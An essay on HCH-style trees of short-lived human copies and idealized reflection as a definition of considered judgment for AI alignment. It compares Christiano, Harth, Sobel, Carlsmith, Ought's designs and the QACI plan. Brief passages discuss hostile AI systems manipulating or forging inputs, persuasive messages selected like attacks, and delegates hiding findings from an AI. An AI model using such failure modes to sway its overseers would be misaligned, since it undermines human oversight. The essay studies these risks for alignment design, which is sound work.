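Udell's condition may be hard to meet. Christiano worried that a large group puts selection pressure on the ideas that spread through it, and that some of these ideas could act like agents with their own aims. Even if none do, a tree can select for persuasive messages by accident. Suppose every copy in cousin_it's tree passes up the most convincing of the ten answers he receives. The tree's final answer is then the most convincing of a billion, which is about 30 bits of selection, slightly more than the 27 bits Christiano felt safe about. In a four-level tree, the final answer is the most convincing of only a thousand, or 10 bits.

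The comparison is rough, because Christiano was thinking of random questions, while the leaves are trying to write honest answers. But it shows how a deep tree of well-meaning Hughs could do some of what an attacker would otherwise have to do himself. Copies can reduce the danger by choosing answers for reasons they can check rather than for how convincing the answers sound.

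## Whether short-lived copies can reflect

A long time budget helps only if Hugh uses the time for something that many brief copies couldn't do for him. For questions of value, people usually call this reflection. Reflection includes several activities, and only some of them require one mind to work for a long time.

### What reflection adds

The most obvious reason to reflect is that Hugh may have his facts wrong. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would do her no good. Many philosophers who think that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for them therefore appeal to idealization, the idea that what matters is what she would want under better conditions for thinking, for instance if she knew how the marriage would go.

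The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has collected examples of what idealization might correct. One man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child. He also sees no relevant difference between the two cases, so he must give up one of his three beliefs. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows the money could save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away.

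A tree can easily handle the first example. One copy finds out that the puppy is a robot and writes a sentence saying so, and every reader above then knows it too. Inconsistency is harder to handle. A copy can report that three of Hugh's beliefs conflict, and every reader will recognize all three because he holds them himself. But somebody still has to decide which one to give up, and two copies who each spend an hour on it may decide differently.

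Denny's case is the hardest, because he already has the facts. A copy who spends his hour picturing the children may end up wanting to give the money away. If he reports "I pictured them and changed my mind", the root learns that this happened but hasn't had the experience. The copy could write a letter moving enough to change the root in the same way, but moving letters also work for bad causes. The root would have to do some of the imagining himself, which takes time.

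### One hour or a hundred years

Rafael Harth compared the root of a tree of one-hour copies with a single person who thinks for a hundred years, and asked what the difference was. One can easily believe that the person would become extraordinarily capable and still doubt that the root would.

He didn't think it was decomposition, because people also decompose problems when they think alone. To test this, he multiplied 12 by 17 in his head and wrote down every thought. He couldn't see the answer in one step, so he thought of an easier question, 10 × 17, then another, 2 × 17, and finally added 170 and 34. People choosing a Christmas present similarly ask themselves what their friend's hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. Both the hundred-year thinker and the root can let each question depend on the previous answer.

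Harth found two differences between the root and the other thinker. The first, which Harth called the alternating problem, is that the root can switch between asking and answering only as many times as fit in an hour, while the other thinker can do so millions of times. The second, the translation problem, is that whatever copies learn from each other has to pass through text. If a thousand hours of work go on below the root, he receives a document rather than the experience of doing that work.

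To see how much alternating matters, Harth assumed that each answer increases a thinker's understanding by a fixed fraction c, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. After n questions, understanding has grown by a factor of

(1 + c)^n.

Suppose the root asks 12 questions in his hour and each answer increases his understanding by half. His understanding then grows about 130-fold. The lone thinker has no helpers to give him complete answers, so Harth assumed he gains only a thousandth as much from each question. At ten seconds per question, he would still catch up with the root after 27 hours and have almost all of his century left.

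The model also implies that depth can't make up for a short time budget. Once every copy receives perfect answers, further levels add nothing. One-hour copies therefore can't answer a question that requires understanding to grow 200-fold, however deep the tree is. Copies with two hours could ask 24 questions and increase their understanding nearly 17,000-fold.

Real progress isn't this smooth, as Harth acknowledged. The limit also disappears if copies can write down what they understand, because the next copy can start from there. Suppose reading the notes takes 50 minutes, which leaves time for two questions and a growth factor of 2.25. A chain of copies then makes progress only if more than 44 percent of each writer's understanding reaches the next reader. That seems easy for a list of facts, but it may not be for a sense of which considerations matter most.

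The root could also ask for help choosing his questions. Harth doubted that asking "What is the best way to think about this?" would help much, because good questions tend to come from earlier answers. If so, finding the perfect questions is about as hard as solving the problem. A root who asked for help halfway through would also have to explain everything he had worked out so far before anyone could suggest what to ask next.

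### Whether long thought comes in pieces

Harth's claim about ordinary thinking seems to support using a tree of copies. If a century of thought is already a series of small steps, it should be possible to give each step to a different copy.

Multiplication can be divided among copies because the person who adds 170 and 34 doesn't need to have worked out 170 himself. But Ought's definition of this way of working describes the small tasks as "mostly independent", and the steps in one person's thinking often depend on one another. Suppose Hugh is deciding whether his father should move into a care home. He spends an afternoon at the home, and a week later an argument about the cost no longer impresses him. A transcript of his thoughts would contain ordinary questions about money, staff and distance. Fresh copies could answer all of them and still weigh the cost as Hugh did before the visit.

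Harth seems right that long thought contains decomposition, but it doesn't follow that decomposition can replace long thought. He came to a similar conclusion. While writing his series of essays, he drafted whole posts on subproblems that turned out to be the wrong ones, and he thought he had to write them to discover this. When he got stuck, he wanted another angle on the whole problem more than an answer to a subproblem. He suspected that finding the right decomposition might be most of the work, and that this part mostly can't be decomposed.

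Harth was asking how capable a tree can be, and a definition of Hugh's considered judgment doesn't need Hugh to become a genius. But the translation problem is probably worse for moral questions than for mathematical ones. A mathematician who loses the intuition behind a proof can still check its lines, whereas Hugh may have nothing left to check if he loses the experience behind a change of heart.

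### A definition with one long-lived thinker

Christiano's earlier attempt at such a definition, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), relied on a single long-lived thinker. He presented it as the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find out what is good instead of specifying what is good.

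The 2023 essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes the proposal, which is to take a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The goal is then whatever utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) the person comes up with.

In this version, only the final result has to fit into a message. Hugh can take forty years to change his outlook if he needs to, but in that time he could also become someone whose verdict his friends, or he himself at the start, would reject.

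The same essay objects that the verdict may depend on whose brain it is, when in that person's life the simulation starts, what the surroundings are and how long it runs. Even hunger is a problem, because hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, but someone who never gets hungry might lose some of the empathy that moral judgment depends on. The essay concedes that the person's views may eventually settle, in which case it would matter less when the simulation stopped. HCH leaves most of these choices open too.

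Christiano later named another drawback of the 2012 version, which he called minor. It relies on hypothetical people who are very unlike real people and might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In a newer proposal, people delegate to their own near-future selves, who live ordinary lives under the protection of an AI system and can delegate further.

He saw a difficulty there too. Someone far along the chain may become wiser and realize that something went wrong in the past. Reporting this would lead the AI system to choose a different future in which that person never exists, so they have a reason to keep quiet. A Hugh who has changed over a century could have a similar reason, to protect the values he has acquired.

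### Learning what a life is like

Philosophers argued about idealized advisers long before anyone proposed a tree of copies. On a full-information account of well-being, what is good for Hugh is what he would want for himself if he knew everything relevant about the lives he could lead. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this approach is unworkable because one person has no satisfactory way to acquire all that knowledge.

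The adviser might learn about each life from reports. Sobel objects that some things about a life can only be learned by living it. Hugh can read every book about parenthood and still not know what being a father would be like for him.

A person could instead live the lives one after another, but each life would change how he experiences the next. Somebody who has already lived in six capital cities can't find out what it is like to live contentedly in one village and never see anything else. He can only act the villager's part or live a different life.

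Amnesia between the lives would solve that problem, since the adviser would live each one afresh, forget it, and remember them all only at the end. But his standards differed from life to life, so the monk he once was and the father he once was may rank the same two lives in opposite ways, and it isn't clear which of them should decide. Sobel also suggested that so many memories might drive the adviser mad, or that he might find his original self so pathetic that he would wish that self dead. Some critics reply that these objections treat an ideal adviser too much like a human being. That reply isn't available for HCH, since the copies are human beings.

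Sobel's three versions map onto trees quite well, though he wasn't writing about trees. A hundred-year Hugh who tries out different ways of living corresponds to Sobel's adviser who lives them in sequence. A tree is closer to the version with amnesia, except that no memories need to be erased. One copy can live in a monastery while another raises a child, and neither remembers the other's life because both started from the same moment.

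The tree has no final step in which one person remembers everything. The monk and the father each write to the root, who has lived neither life and has only their reports. This spares him the flood of memories but brings back Sobel's first objection. With a time budget of an hour, even the copies' reports aren't first-hand, because an hour in a monastery is too short to experience a monk's life.

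Defenders of full-information accounts answer that the adviser's comparisons needn't be perfect. People compare things imperfectly all the time, and some pairs of lives may have no correct ranking. That reply helps the tree too, as long as the reports are good enough to rule out the lives Hugh would clearly hate.

### Advice that Hugh could accept

Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review. The first is that what is good for someone has to connect with what they care about. To fully understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser needs empathy. If the woman herself has none, she may not be moved by what the adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

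Her second objection concerns the adviser's own character. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. Fully appreciating each life takes a particular kind of person. Someone who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left with which to prefer one to the other.

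Norlin thought Rosati had shown only that such an adviser is very puzzling to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also pointed out that her arguments about advisers who know everything don't apply to accounts based on what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing.

A tree of short-lived copies fits this more modest kind of account. Its root is Hugh, an hour older, with his usual tastes and some letters to read. His recommendations are likely to connect with what Hugh cares about, which is less certain for someone who has been thinking for a hundred years. But the root can't fully appreciate a life that would require him to become a different kind of person.

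Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that a fully informed Hugh can't reasonably want the actual Hugh to have a desire that would be irrational for him to have. The actual Hugh must therefore be able to acquire the desire rationally, which limits the advice to what the informed self could reliably convey. On this view, having to put everything into messages isn't purely a defect of the tree, because a recommendation that no message could justify to Hugh may not be good advice for him.

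That could make short-lived copies seem too conservative, able to endorse only the man Hugh already is. Rosati made a similar complaint about full-information accounts, which she thought identify a person with their current motivations and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by treating a person's ideals as part of their motivations. If Hugh is impatient but wishes he weren't, every copy has the same wish. A copy can therefore recommend within its hour that Hugh become more patient, even though it doesn't have time to become more patient itself.

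### No natural place to stop

Carlsmith is more sceptical that any idealized self could be the final authority. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons it can't explain to him, and it thinks choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether this self has discovered something precious or become an alien. He also doesn't see what fact would settle the question, because on this view its attitudes are what make things valuable for him.

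He also gives a more everyday example. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and Hugh, an altruist, learns that it would convert him too. Hugh would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. A hundred-year thinker will almost certainly read it at some point. In a tree of one-hour copies, a few may read it and write enthusiastic letters, but the copies who receive them are still altruists.

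Approving of one's own method doesn't help much either. If a procedure makes someone love paperclips, he will probably approve of the procedure for that reason. This is a problem for Christiano's condition J = R^J, which requires only self-consistency, so a thoroughly converted Hugh could easily meet it.

Carlsmith considers a process with checks, in which ten copies of himself think for a thousand years and another ten approve every step after thinking for a thousand years themselves. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years or another layer of checking. He finds no reason within the idea of idealization to stop at any particular number, since a bigger one is always possible. The same question applies to any particular depth and time budget for Hugh's tree.

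The philosopher David Enoch's work suggests a simpler puzzle. We replace a watch's flat battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Likewise, if the tree's answer is correct by definition, it is hard to say what a copy with a day to think gets right that a copy with 15 minutes gets wrong. Hugh can answer that he already trusts his slower judgments more. That seems a good enough reason to prefer a day, but it makes the right settings depend on what he happens to believe about thinking, and he could be wrong about that too.

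Carlsmith hopes that many reasonable procedures would at least agree on some things. For example, hardly any of his possible idealized selves would want to spend their resources eating bricks. Where these selves disagree, he regards them as advisers he can choose whether to follow. He is inclined to listen to an imagined ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and watch anything but is not much cleverer than he is. His trust begins to fade as the ghost builds civilizations and alters its own mind.

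### The case for brief copies

The case for keeping copies short-lived is roughly that a copy starts as the Hugh his friends know, and an hour is too short for him to become someone else. Every new copy in a tree starts from the same Hugh, whereas a single thinker's changes accumulate. He may lose interest in the question, grow attached to a theory because he has defended it for thirty years, or forget what mattered to him at the start, and nobody corrects him.

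One defender of Christiano's approach tried to turn this into a proof by induction. The argument starts with questions that are very unlikely to change Hugh's values within an hour. A Hugh with intact values would never deliberately turn a harmless question into a corrupting one, so the questions he passes on are also harmless, and the same reasoning applies to each copy who receives them. Repeating the process with random variations and voting on the results should remove accidents. If all this holds, no copy's values drift anywhere in the tree. The defender thought it clearly holds for problems in the board game Go, because seeing a Go position would not corrupt anyone's values.

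A critic replied that philosophical questions are different. One copy may have a sincere but mistaken epiphany and pass it on, and voting won't remove it if Hugh is prone to that mistake. The tree's answers also influence the questions people ask next, so those questions may no longer be harmless. The critic thought nobody could give a rigorous argument about such a system without first understanding what makes philosophical reasoning correct. The defender found these objections reasonable and had no good response.

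Values can also drift through the answers even when no copy changes much. Suppose Hugh asks what share of his income he should give away. On his own he would say 10 percent. Each copy above the last level reads the answer from below, finds it a little low, and raises it by a twentieth. At depth nine the tree's answer is 15.5 percent, and at depth 48 it is more than Hugh earns. Every copy still has Hugh's values and would have said 10 percent if asked for his own view.

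A copy can prevent this by also consulting his own judgment. If he averages his unaided 10 percent with the figure he would have recommended after reading the reply, the answer never rises above about 10.5 percent, however deep the tree. But this averaging also prevents progress. Perhaps years of careful thought would convince Hugh to give away 30 percent, and he would be glad of the change. The tree would never reach that figure, because each copy would pull the answer back toward what Hugh thinks now.

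Sending arguments instead of figures helps, because each argument then has to convince a new copy of Hugh who has not spent years getting used to the idea. Someone who thinks for a hundred years never faces such a reader. Still, each step in a long series can look reasonable to a new copy, yet the series can lead to a conclusion that Hugh would reject if he saw all the steps. Another copy could read the whole series and compare its end with its beginning, but an hour may be too short to do this for an argument that took a thousand copies to build.

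How much protection Hugh wants depends on how settled his values are. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that someone deeply unsure what to value has much to gain from open-ended reflection and little to lose, while someone with firm convictions also risks losing them. If Hugh is certain that cruelty is wrong but has no idea how much he owes future generations, he might want short-lived copies for the first question and long-lived ones for the second.

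### Philosophical luck

Starting every copy from the same Hugh preserves his mistakes along with his values. Charlie Steiner considered a tree whose root has to make philosophical progress but is stuck in an unproductive frame of mind. Every copy starts out stuck in the same frame, and they divide up the question and interpret the answers to fit it. Steiner gave each copy about two weeks and noted that people don't usually make much philosophical progress in that time.

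The root may know about this danger and ask his copies to search widely for arguments that could change his mind. Steiner expected such a search to find attractors, the self-repeating patterns he had worried about, more readily than the truth. He concluded that the tree's answers to subjective questions depend heavily on "philosophical luck".

A rough calculation shows why having many copies doesn't solve this. Suppose Hugh believes a misleading picture of morality and has a 2 percent chance per year of abandoning it. After a hundred years of thinking, he has an 87 percent chance of having done so. cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion copies, with an hour each, contains over a thousand times as much thinking, and about 2,500 of its copies would abandon the picture. But nearly all of them report to someone who still believes it. To that reader, the letter looks like the work of a copy who has gone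 off on a tangent, and he has less than an hour to find out whether it is.

This assumes that the chance of breaking free is the same in every hour. If breaking free takes years of growing dissatisfaction, none of the one-hour copies would manage it. If it takes only the right argument, one letter might free everyone who reads it, and then the tree would do better than the lone thinker.

The hundred-year thinker also needs luck. Carlsmith notes that people's values often depend on whom they meet and which books they read first, and he suspects that this could remain true even of someone who eventually reads everything. From the same starting point, Hugh might become a Stoic or a libertarian, depending on how his century went. In the tree, the luck is mostly in the moment when someone copies him.

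That kind of luck can be measured, at least in the definition, by specifying a hundred trees instead of one, each starting from Hugh on a different day of the same year. If 97 of them give the same advice, the day hardly matters. If they split 60 to 40, the advice depends partly on whether Hugh had just read a persuasive book or slept badly. This comparison wouldn't reveal a frame of mind that lasted all year or show which group was right.

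## Trees that combine different depth and time limits

A tree can be shallow or deep, and its copies can have minutes or hours. The table compares the four combinations.

| Tree | Good for | Likeliest failure | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, minutes | Questions Hugh can almost answer at once | His first impression passes for his considered view | Ought's single 15-minute worker |
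| Deep, minutes | Large jobs with separate parts | Copies lose the context and pass on each other's mistakes | Ought's 15-minute workers with many helpers |
| Shallow, hours | Questions that take study or a change of outlook | One copy takes a wrong turn and few others are there to notice | Christiano's 2012 thinker, who reflects alone for centuries |
| Deep, hours | Questions that need both | Long-lived patterns and persuasive mistakes build up over many levels | cousin_it's ten-level tree, or Kosoy's chain of two-week rounds |

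Nobody defends a shallow tree of hurried copies as an account of considered judgment. Ought includes a single worker with 15 minutes only as a starting point for better designs. Deep trees of short-lived copies get more criticism, for example from Yudkowsky in the MIRI exchange.

A deep tree with long time budgets can do everything the others can, because a copy given a day can stop after 15 minutes and doesn't have to consult anyone. If computation is not a constraint, forbidding the extra time or levels makes sense only if Hugh would misuse them. Most designs in Ought's taxonomy are less drastic than a uniform limit. They loosen one restriction and keep the others.

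### Dividing calls and passing on notes

One design replaces the fixed last level with a call budget. The root starts with a total number of calls. Whenever a copy asks a subquestion, he limits how many calls his helper may use, and the helper returns any unused calls.

Suppose the total is 1,111 calls, counting the root, as in a four-level tree with ten helpers per copy. In the uniform tree, each of the root's helpers gets 111 calls however easy his question is. With a call budget, the root can allow ten calls for each of nine easy questions and still have 1,020 for a hard one. The copy who gets the hard question could use them for a chain a thousand levels deep. The tree still ends, because every call uses up part of the budget.

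The root has to set these limits before anyone has worked on the questions. If he asks one question at a time, he can reuse whatever a helper leaves unused, so a generous limit wastes little. A low one may cut off a helper who was nearly done. The answer can also depend arbitrarily on the exact total. For example, suppose Hugh always reverses the advice he gets about his savings, and each copy passes the question on with all his remaining calls. The answer is then "give now" with 1,111 calls and "wait" with 1,112.

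Ought also describes a chain of workers who leave notes for each other. Each one receives the original problem, the latest partial answer and the number of turns left. Thirty-two turns add up to eight hours, though each copy lives for at most 15 minutes. Because they all see the original problem, they know what the work is for. A copy who sees that only two turns remain knows to finish instead of starting a new approach.

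The chain works only if each successor can read the notes in time, which the relay players often couldn't do. The chain also brings back some of the value drift that short turns are supposed to prevent. The thirtieth copy starts out as Hugh, but he inherits the conclusions of the 29 copies before him and has only a few minutes to question them.

### References and follow-up questions

References, or pointers, let a copy pass on a text without reading it. For example, Ought imagines giving a book to a worker who sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. In theory the gain is large, because pointers remove the EXP limit on text-only trees.

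Pointers let copies pass on longer messages without lengthening anyone's turn. Suppose one copy spends a month in a monastery and writes fifty pages about it. With pointers, hurried copies on the levels above can forward all fifty pages to the root instead of a one-line summary. The root then needs about an hour to read them, so pointers help little if the root has only 15 minutes.

Forwarding a text this way also preserves it exactly. Even a fragile pattern such as Steiner's flashing lights would still be intact when someone finally opened the pointer, and the copies who forwarded it would have no chance to notice anything odd.

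In Christiano's original tree, a helper sends one answer and can't be consulted again. His later version, "strong HCH", lets a copy ask the same helper another question, and the helper remembers their earlier exchange. The copy who reported on the diary could then explain what he meant by "probably genuine".

Follow-up questions give a helper more total thinking time. If every message gives him a fresh 15 minutes, five messages give him 75. A root with 15 minutes could hardly send more than five, if he needs five minutes for his own question and answer and two for each exchange. But copies can send each other pointers to helpers, so that somebody else can continue the conversation. One helper could then think for years, even though everybody who questions him has only 15 minutes.

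The tree would then contain a long-lived thinker, which a short time budget is meant to rule out. Yudkowsky's one-day cap on each copy's total running time prevents this. One commenter had a different worry about trained versions of strong HCH. If the helper is already more capable than the human, the human could keep questioning the same helper and might have nothing useful left to do.

In Ought's version, a copy can also save a helper at any point and question the saved version as often as he likes. This gives Hugh a test for persuasion that he lacks in ordinary life. Suppose a helper reads Carlsmith's novel, which turns altruists into egoists, and then writes a defence of egoism. The root can show that defence to the version he saved before the helper read the novel. If the arguments don't persuade that version, the novel probably changed the helper's mind by some other means. Real workers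 can't return to an earlier state, so Ought would again rely on new workers and written notes.

### Work that later copies can correct

Follow-up questions help only if somebody suspects a problem. Ought also considers a design in which all the work stays open to later changes. Each copy has a workspace, a page that holds his question, subquestions and answer, and others can still edit it after he has answered. The root's page starts with an empty answer. Copies visit the pages in turn, and each makes one small improvement or leaves the page alone. If an answer changes, the page above becomes "stale", which means another copy must look at it again. If somebody rewrites a subquestion, the page below becomes stale too.

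In an ordinary tree, a bad decomposition at the root spoils all the work below it. Here a later visitor can replace that decomposition, so no single copy has to get the whole structure right within his time budget.

Visitors can also spoil good work. Suppose a visitor repairs a wrong answer with probability u and spoils a right one with probability v. After many visits, the chance that the answer is wrong approaches

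v / (u + v).

If u is 20 percent and v is 1 percent, this is about 5 percent. Revision then helps a lot with questions that Hugh initially gets wrong 30 percent of the time, but it makes answers less reliable on questions that he initially gets wrong only 1 percent of the time. Overwriting makes this worse, because a visitor who sees only the latest version may restore a paragraph that somebody deleted for a good reason.

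It is also unclear when the work is finished. A new answer can prompt a better question, the answer to that question can prompt another revision, and nothing guarantees that the pages will ever stop changing. Ought notes that no copy can choose which page to revise next, because each copy sees only one page, but suggests that looping through all of them may be good enough in theory. A definition of Hugh's judgment would need a rule for when to take the answer, and that rule could be as arbitrary as the choice of a last level.

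Ought also suggests letting a copy call up a record of the whole tree, including the copies above him. For example, a copy who has to report a distance could look up which unit would be most useful without asking. Copies could also search the record for failures that look harmless on any one page. But a large record is too long for one copy to read, so they would have to divide it up. Ought suspects that this may be hard for the same reasons the original problem was hard to divide.

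### Longer turns for some copies

A tree could also give more time to the copies who need it most. A tree of depth six in which each copy has three helpers contains 1,093 copies, who use 273 hours in total at 15 minutes each. Giving the root eight hours raises the total by about 3 percent, and giving the root and his three helpers eight hours each raises it by 11 percent. Giving the 729 leaves eight hours each would multiply the total by almost 22.

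It makes sense to give the root extra time even when computation is free. Nobody checks his work, and with eight hours he can start again if his first decomposition was poor. But he can't recover what the leaves had no time to discover, and no copy above him will notice if his values drift during the day.

Another option is to let any copy ask for more time. The first copy to receive a question gets 15 minutes. If he replies that he needs longer, the copy above him sends the same question to a fresh copy with twice as much time. A question that takes eight hours first goes through five failed attempts. These take seven hours and 45 minutes, so the total is less than twice what it would have been if the first copy had been given eight hours.

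Letting copies ask for more time relies on them to know when they need it. A copy fixated on a bad idea may feel sure he needs another day, while one who has missed the difficulty may report after ten minutes that the question was easy. The longest turns could therefore go to the copies whose values are most likely to drift.

### Teams in place of one person

All the copies share Hugh's blind spots, whatever the depth and time limits. Kosoy's suggestion of using several people addresses this. If three people each have a blind spot on one question in a hundred, and their blind spots are unrelated, at least two of them will be blind to the same question only about three times in ten thousand.

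Kosoy imagined the team members might communicate through something as simple as forum posts. She would not open the forum to the whole world, because a hostile AI system could then get in. Udell's critic expected any real system to use a group anyway, with software and outside advisers, and suggested reading the H in HCH as "human process" rather than "human".

Teams work best with long time budgets, since people who don't share a memory must explain themselves to each other. Five people with 15 minutes could do little more than introduce their views. A team also loses the shared values that helped make a tree of copies attractive. A copy of Hugh rarely has a reason to mislead him about those values, whereas a friend who thinks Hugh cares too little about animals may write a one-sided report.

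Hugh could limit this by letting other people look for facts and objections while his own copies answer the questions of value. But people often let their values affect which facts they report, so this wouldn't fully separate the facts from the values.

### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Another design, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), gives each copy a fixed period and lets him add as many more as he wants. The AI alignment researcher Tamsin Leake presents it as a conversation between anime characters in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*.

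A computer creates a file with several gigabytes of random data and shows it to Hugh, who has a fixed period to write an answer. The data is so unlikely to occur anywhere else that it can serve as a label for this time and place. Later, someone starts an AI system whose goal depends on what Hugh would have written if the file had contained a real question. Because the period is already over, the AI can't manipulate Hugh into giving a more convenient answer.

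The answer to the real question is a rule that scores the AI system's possible actions. Hugh can return a finished rule or a formula that sends his notes to another Hugh at the start of the same period. That Hugh can do the same or consult several others. So the scheme has a time limit but no depth limit, and Hugh decides how deep the tree goes.

The period in the dialogue is "let's say about a week", with no reason given for choosing that length. An earlier version of the plan gave the person a day and listed longer periods as a possible improvement.

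Reading time limits what one Hugh can tell the next much more than the size of the file does. A gigabyte of plain text would take him about 11,600 hours to read, so in a week of eight-hour days he could read about half a percent of it. The earlier version suggested putting software in the file for each Hugh to improve for the next. He can then use his predecessors' work without reading all of it, much as people use a search engine without reading its code.

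QACI gives a practical reason, unrelated to Hugh's values, to keep each period short. He spends the period in the ordinary world, where a truck might hit him or somebody might launch a dangerous AI system. Leake lists protection against such a launch among the unsolved problems. The mathematics also favours the earliest matching answer, because a later AI system might try to forge one. Hugh can still reflect for centuries in total, spread over many short periods.

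The longer a chain is, the more likely it is that an accident will break it. If one week in ten thousand goes wrong, a century-long chain of 5,200 weeks has about a 41 percent chance of breaking somewhere. Leake's solution is to have several Hughs work in parallel at each stage, so that the Hughs at the next stage can ignore a missing or garbled answer.

Redundancy works less well if the accidents are related. Every Hugh lives through the same week, so a dangerous AI system launched that week would threaten all of them. But the scheme can only be run afterwards if the real week passed without such a disaster, which is some evidence that most of the imagined weeks would too.

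Side-by-side copies also offer little protection against attractors. One character in the dialogue asks about both "weird memetic selection effects" and the truck, but the reply covers only copies who fail to return a coherent answer. A conspiracy theory can be coherent, and if it appeals to one Hugh, it probably appeals to the others. The earlier version proposed recording many periods and choosing among them at random, which would at least keep the result from depending on Hugh's mood in one week.

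### How much do future people count?

Suppose Hugh can pay for one of two projects and asks a tree which to choose. The first would save 100 people this year. The second is a flood barrier that would save 1,000 people in 200 years if it still works then. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that it becomes useless for good, so the chance that it lasts is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.134,

and it saves 134 people on average. If Hugh gives people in 200 years the same weight as people alive today, he should build the barrier. If he gives them less than about three quarters of that weight, he should choose the first project.

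The deep tree has 1,093 copies, with 15 minutes for each. The root asks how likely the barrier is to last, how much less a benefit counts if it comes 200 years later, and whether people alive now have a special claim on him. He gets 13 percent for the first question and "no" for the third. The copy who receives the second question doesn't know that it concerns a barrier. He asks a helper what yearly discount is reasonable. The helper thinks of everything that could go wrong before a distant benefit arrives, and answers 1 percent. Over 200 years, that again leaves 13 percent. The root multiplies 1,000 by both figures, gets 18, and chooses the first project.

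No copy in this tree believed that future people matter less. The root counted the same risk twice, and he had about four minutes to notice. A pointer to the original question might have prevented the mistake, and so might a follow-up question about what the 1 percent was for. A root with eight hours would probably have asked that question. He would then have learned that his copies saw no reason to give later lives less weight, and built the barrier.

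A shallow tree of depth two, in which each copy has eight hours and five helpers, has 31 copies. They use 248 hours in total, slightly less than the deep tree. The root gives the whole question of risk to one helper, who reports 134. A second helper spends the day with families whom the first project would save. He returns convinced that Hugh owes something extra to people he can meet, and recommends giving future people half weight. A third reads diaries from 200 years ago and decides that when people live makes no difference to how much their lives matter.

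The root has most of a day to weigh these two letters. If he agrees with the second helper, he values the barrier at 67 present lives and chooses the first project. If he agrees with the third, he builds the barrier.

| Tree | Weight on a future life | Barrier's value in present lives | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, 15 minutes each | 13%, by mistake | 18 | Save 100 now |
| Deep, with an eight-hour root | 100% | 134 | Build the barrier |
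| Shallow, eight hours, second letter wins | 50% | 67 | Save 100 now |
| Shallow, eight hours, third letter wins | 100% | 134 | Build the barrier |

The deep tree and one version of the shallow tree recommend the same project for unrelated reasons, so comparing only their final advice could hide the effects of depth and time. The deep tree with an eight-hour root avoids the arithmetic mistake, but none of its leaves had time to visit a family, so the root never finds out whether a visit would have changed his mind.

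The deep tree could do better on the facts, because hundreds of copies with 15 minutes could each look up what happened to one old flood barrier. The shallow tree has only 25 leaves, and some are busy with diaries. The facts matter because if the yearly risk is 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the barrier saves only 89 people on average and loses even at full weight.

Hugh would recognize the double counting in the deep tree's record as a mistake as soon as somebody pointed it out. The half weight is harder to judge. Hugh, who hasn't visited the families, may call it sentimental, while the copy who visited them may feel that he finally understood something. The root could send more copies to meet the families, and if nearly all of them came back with the same view, he could rule out one copy's passing mood as the explanation. But he still wouldn't know whether they had learned something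 or had all been swayed in the same way.
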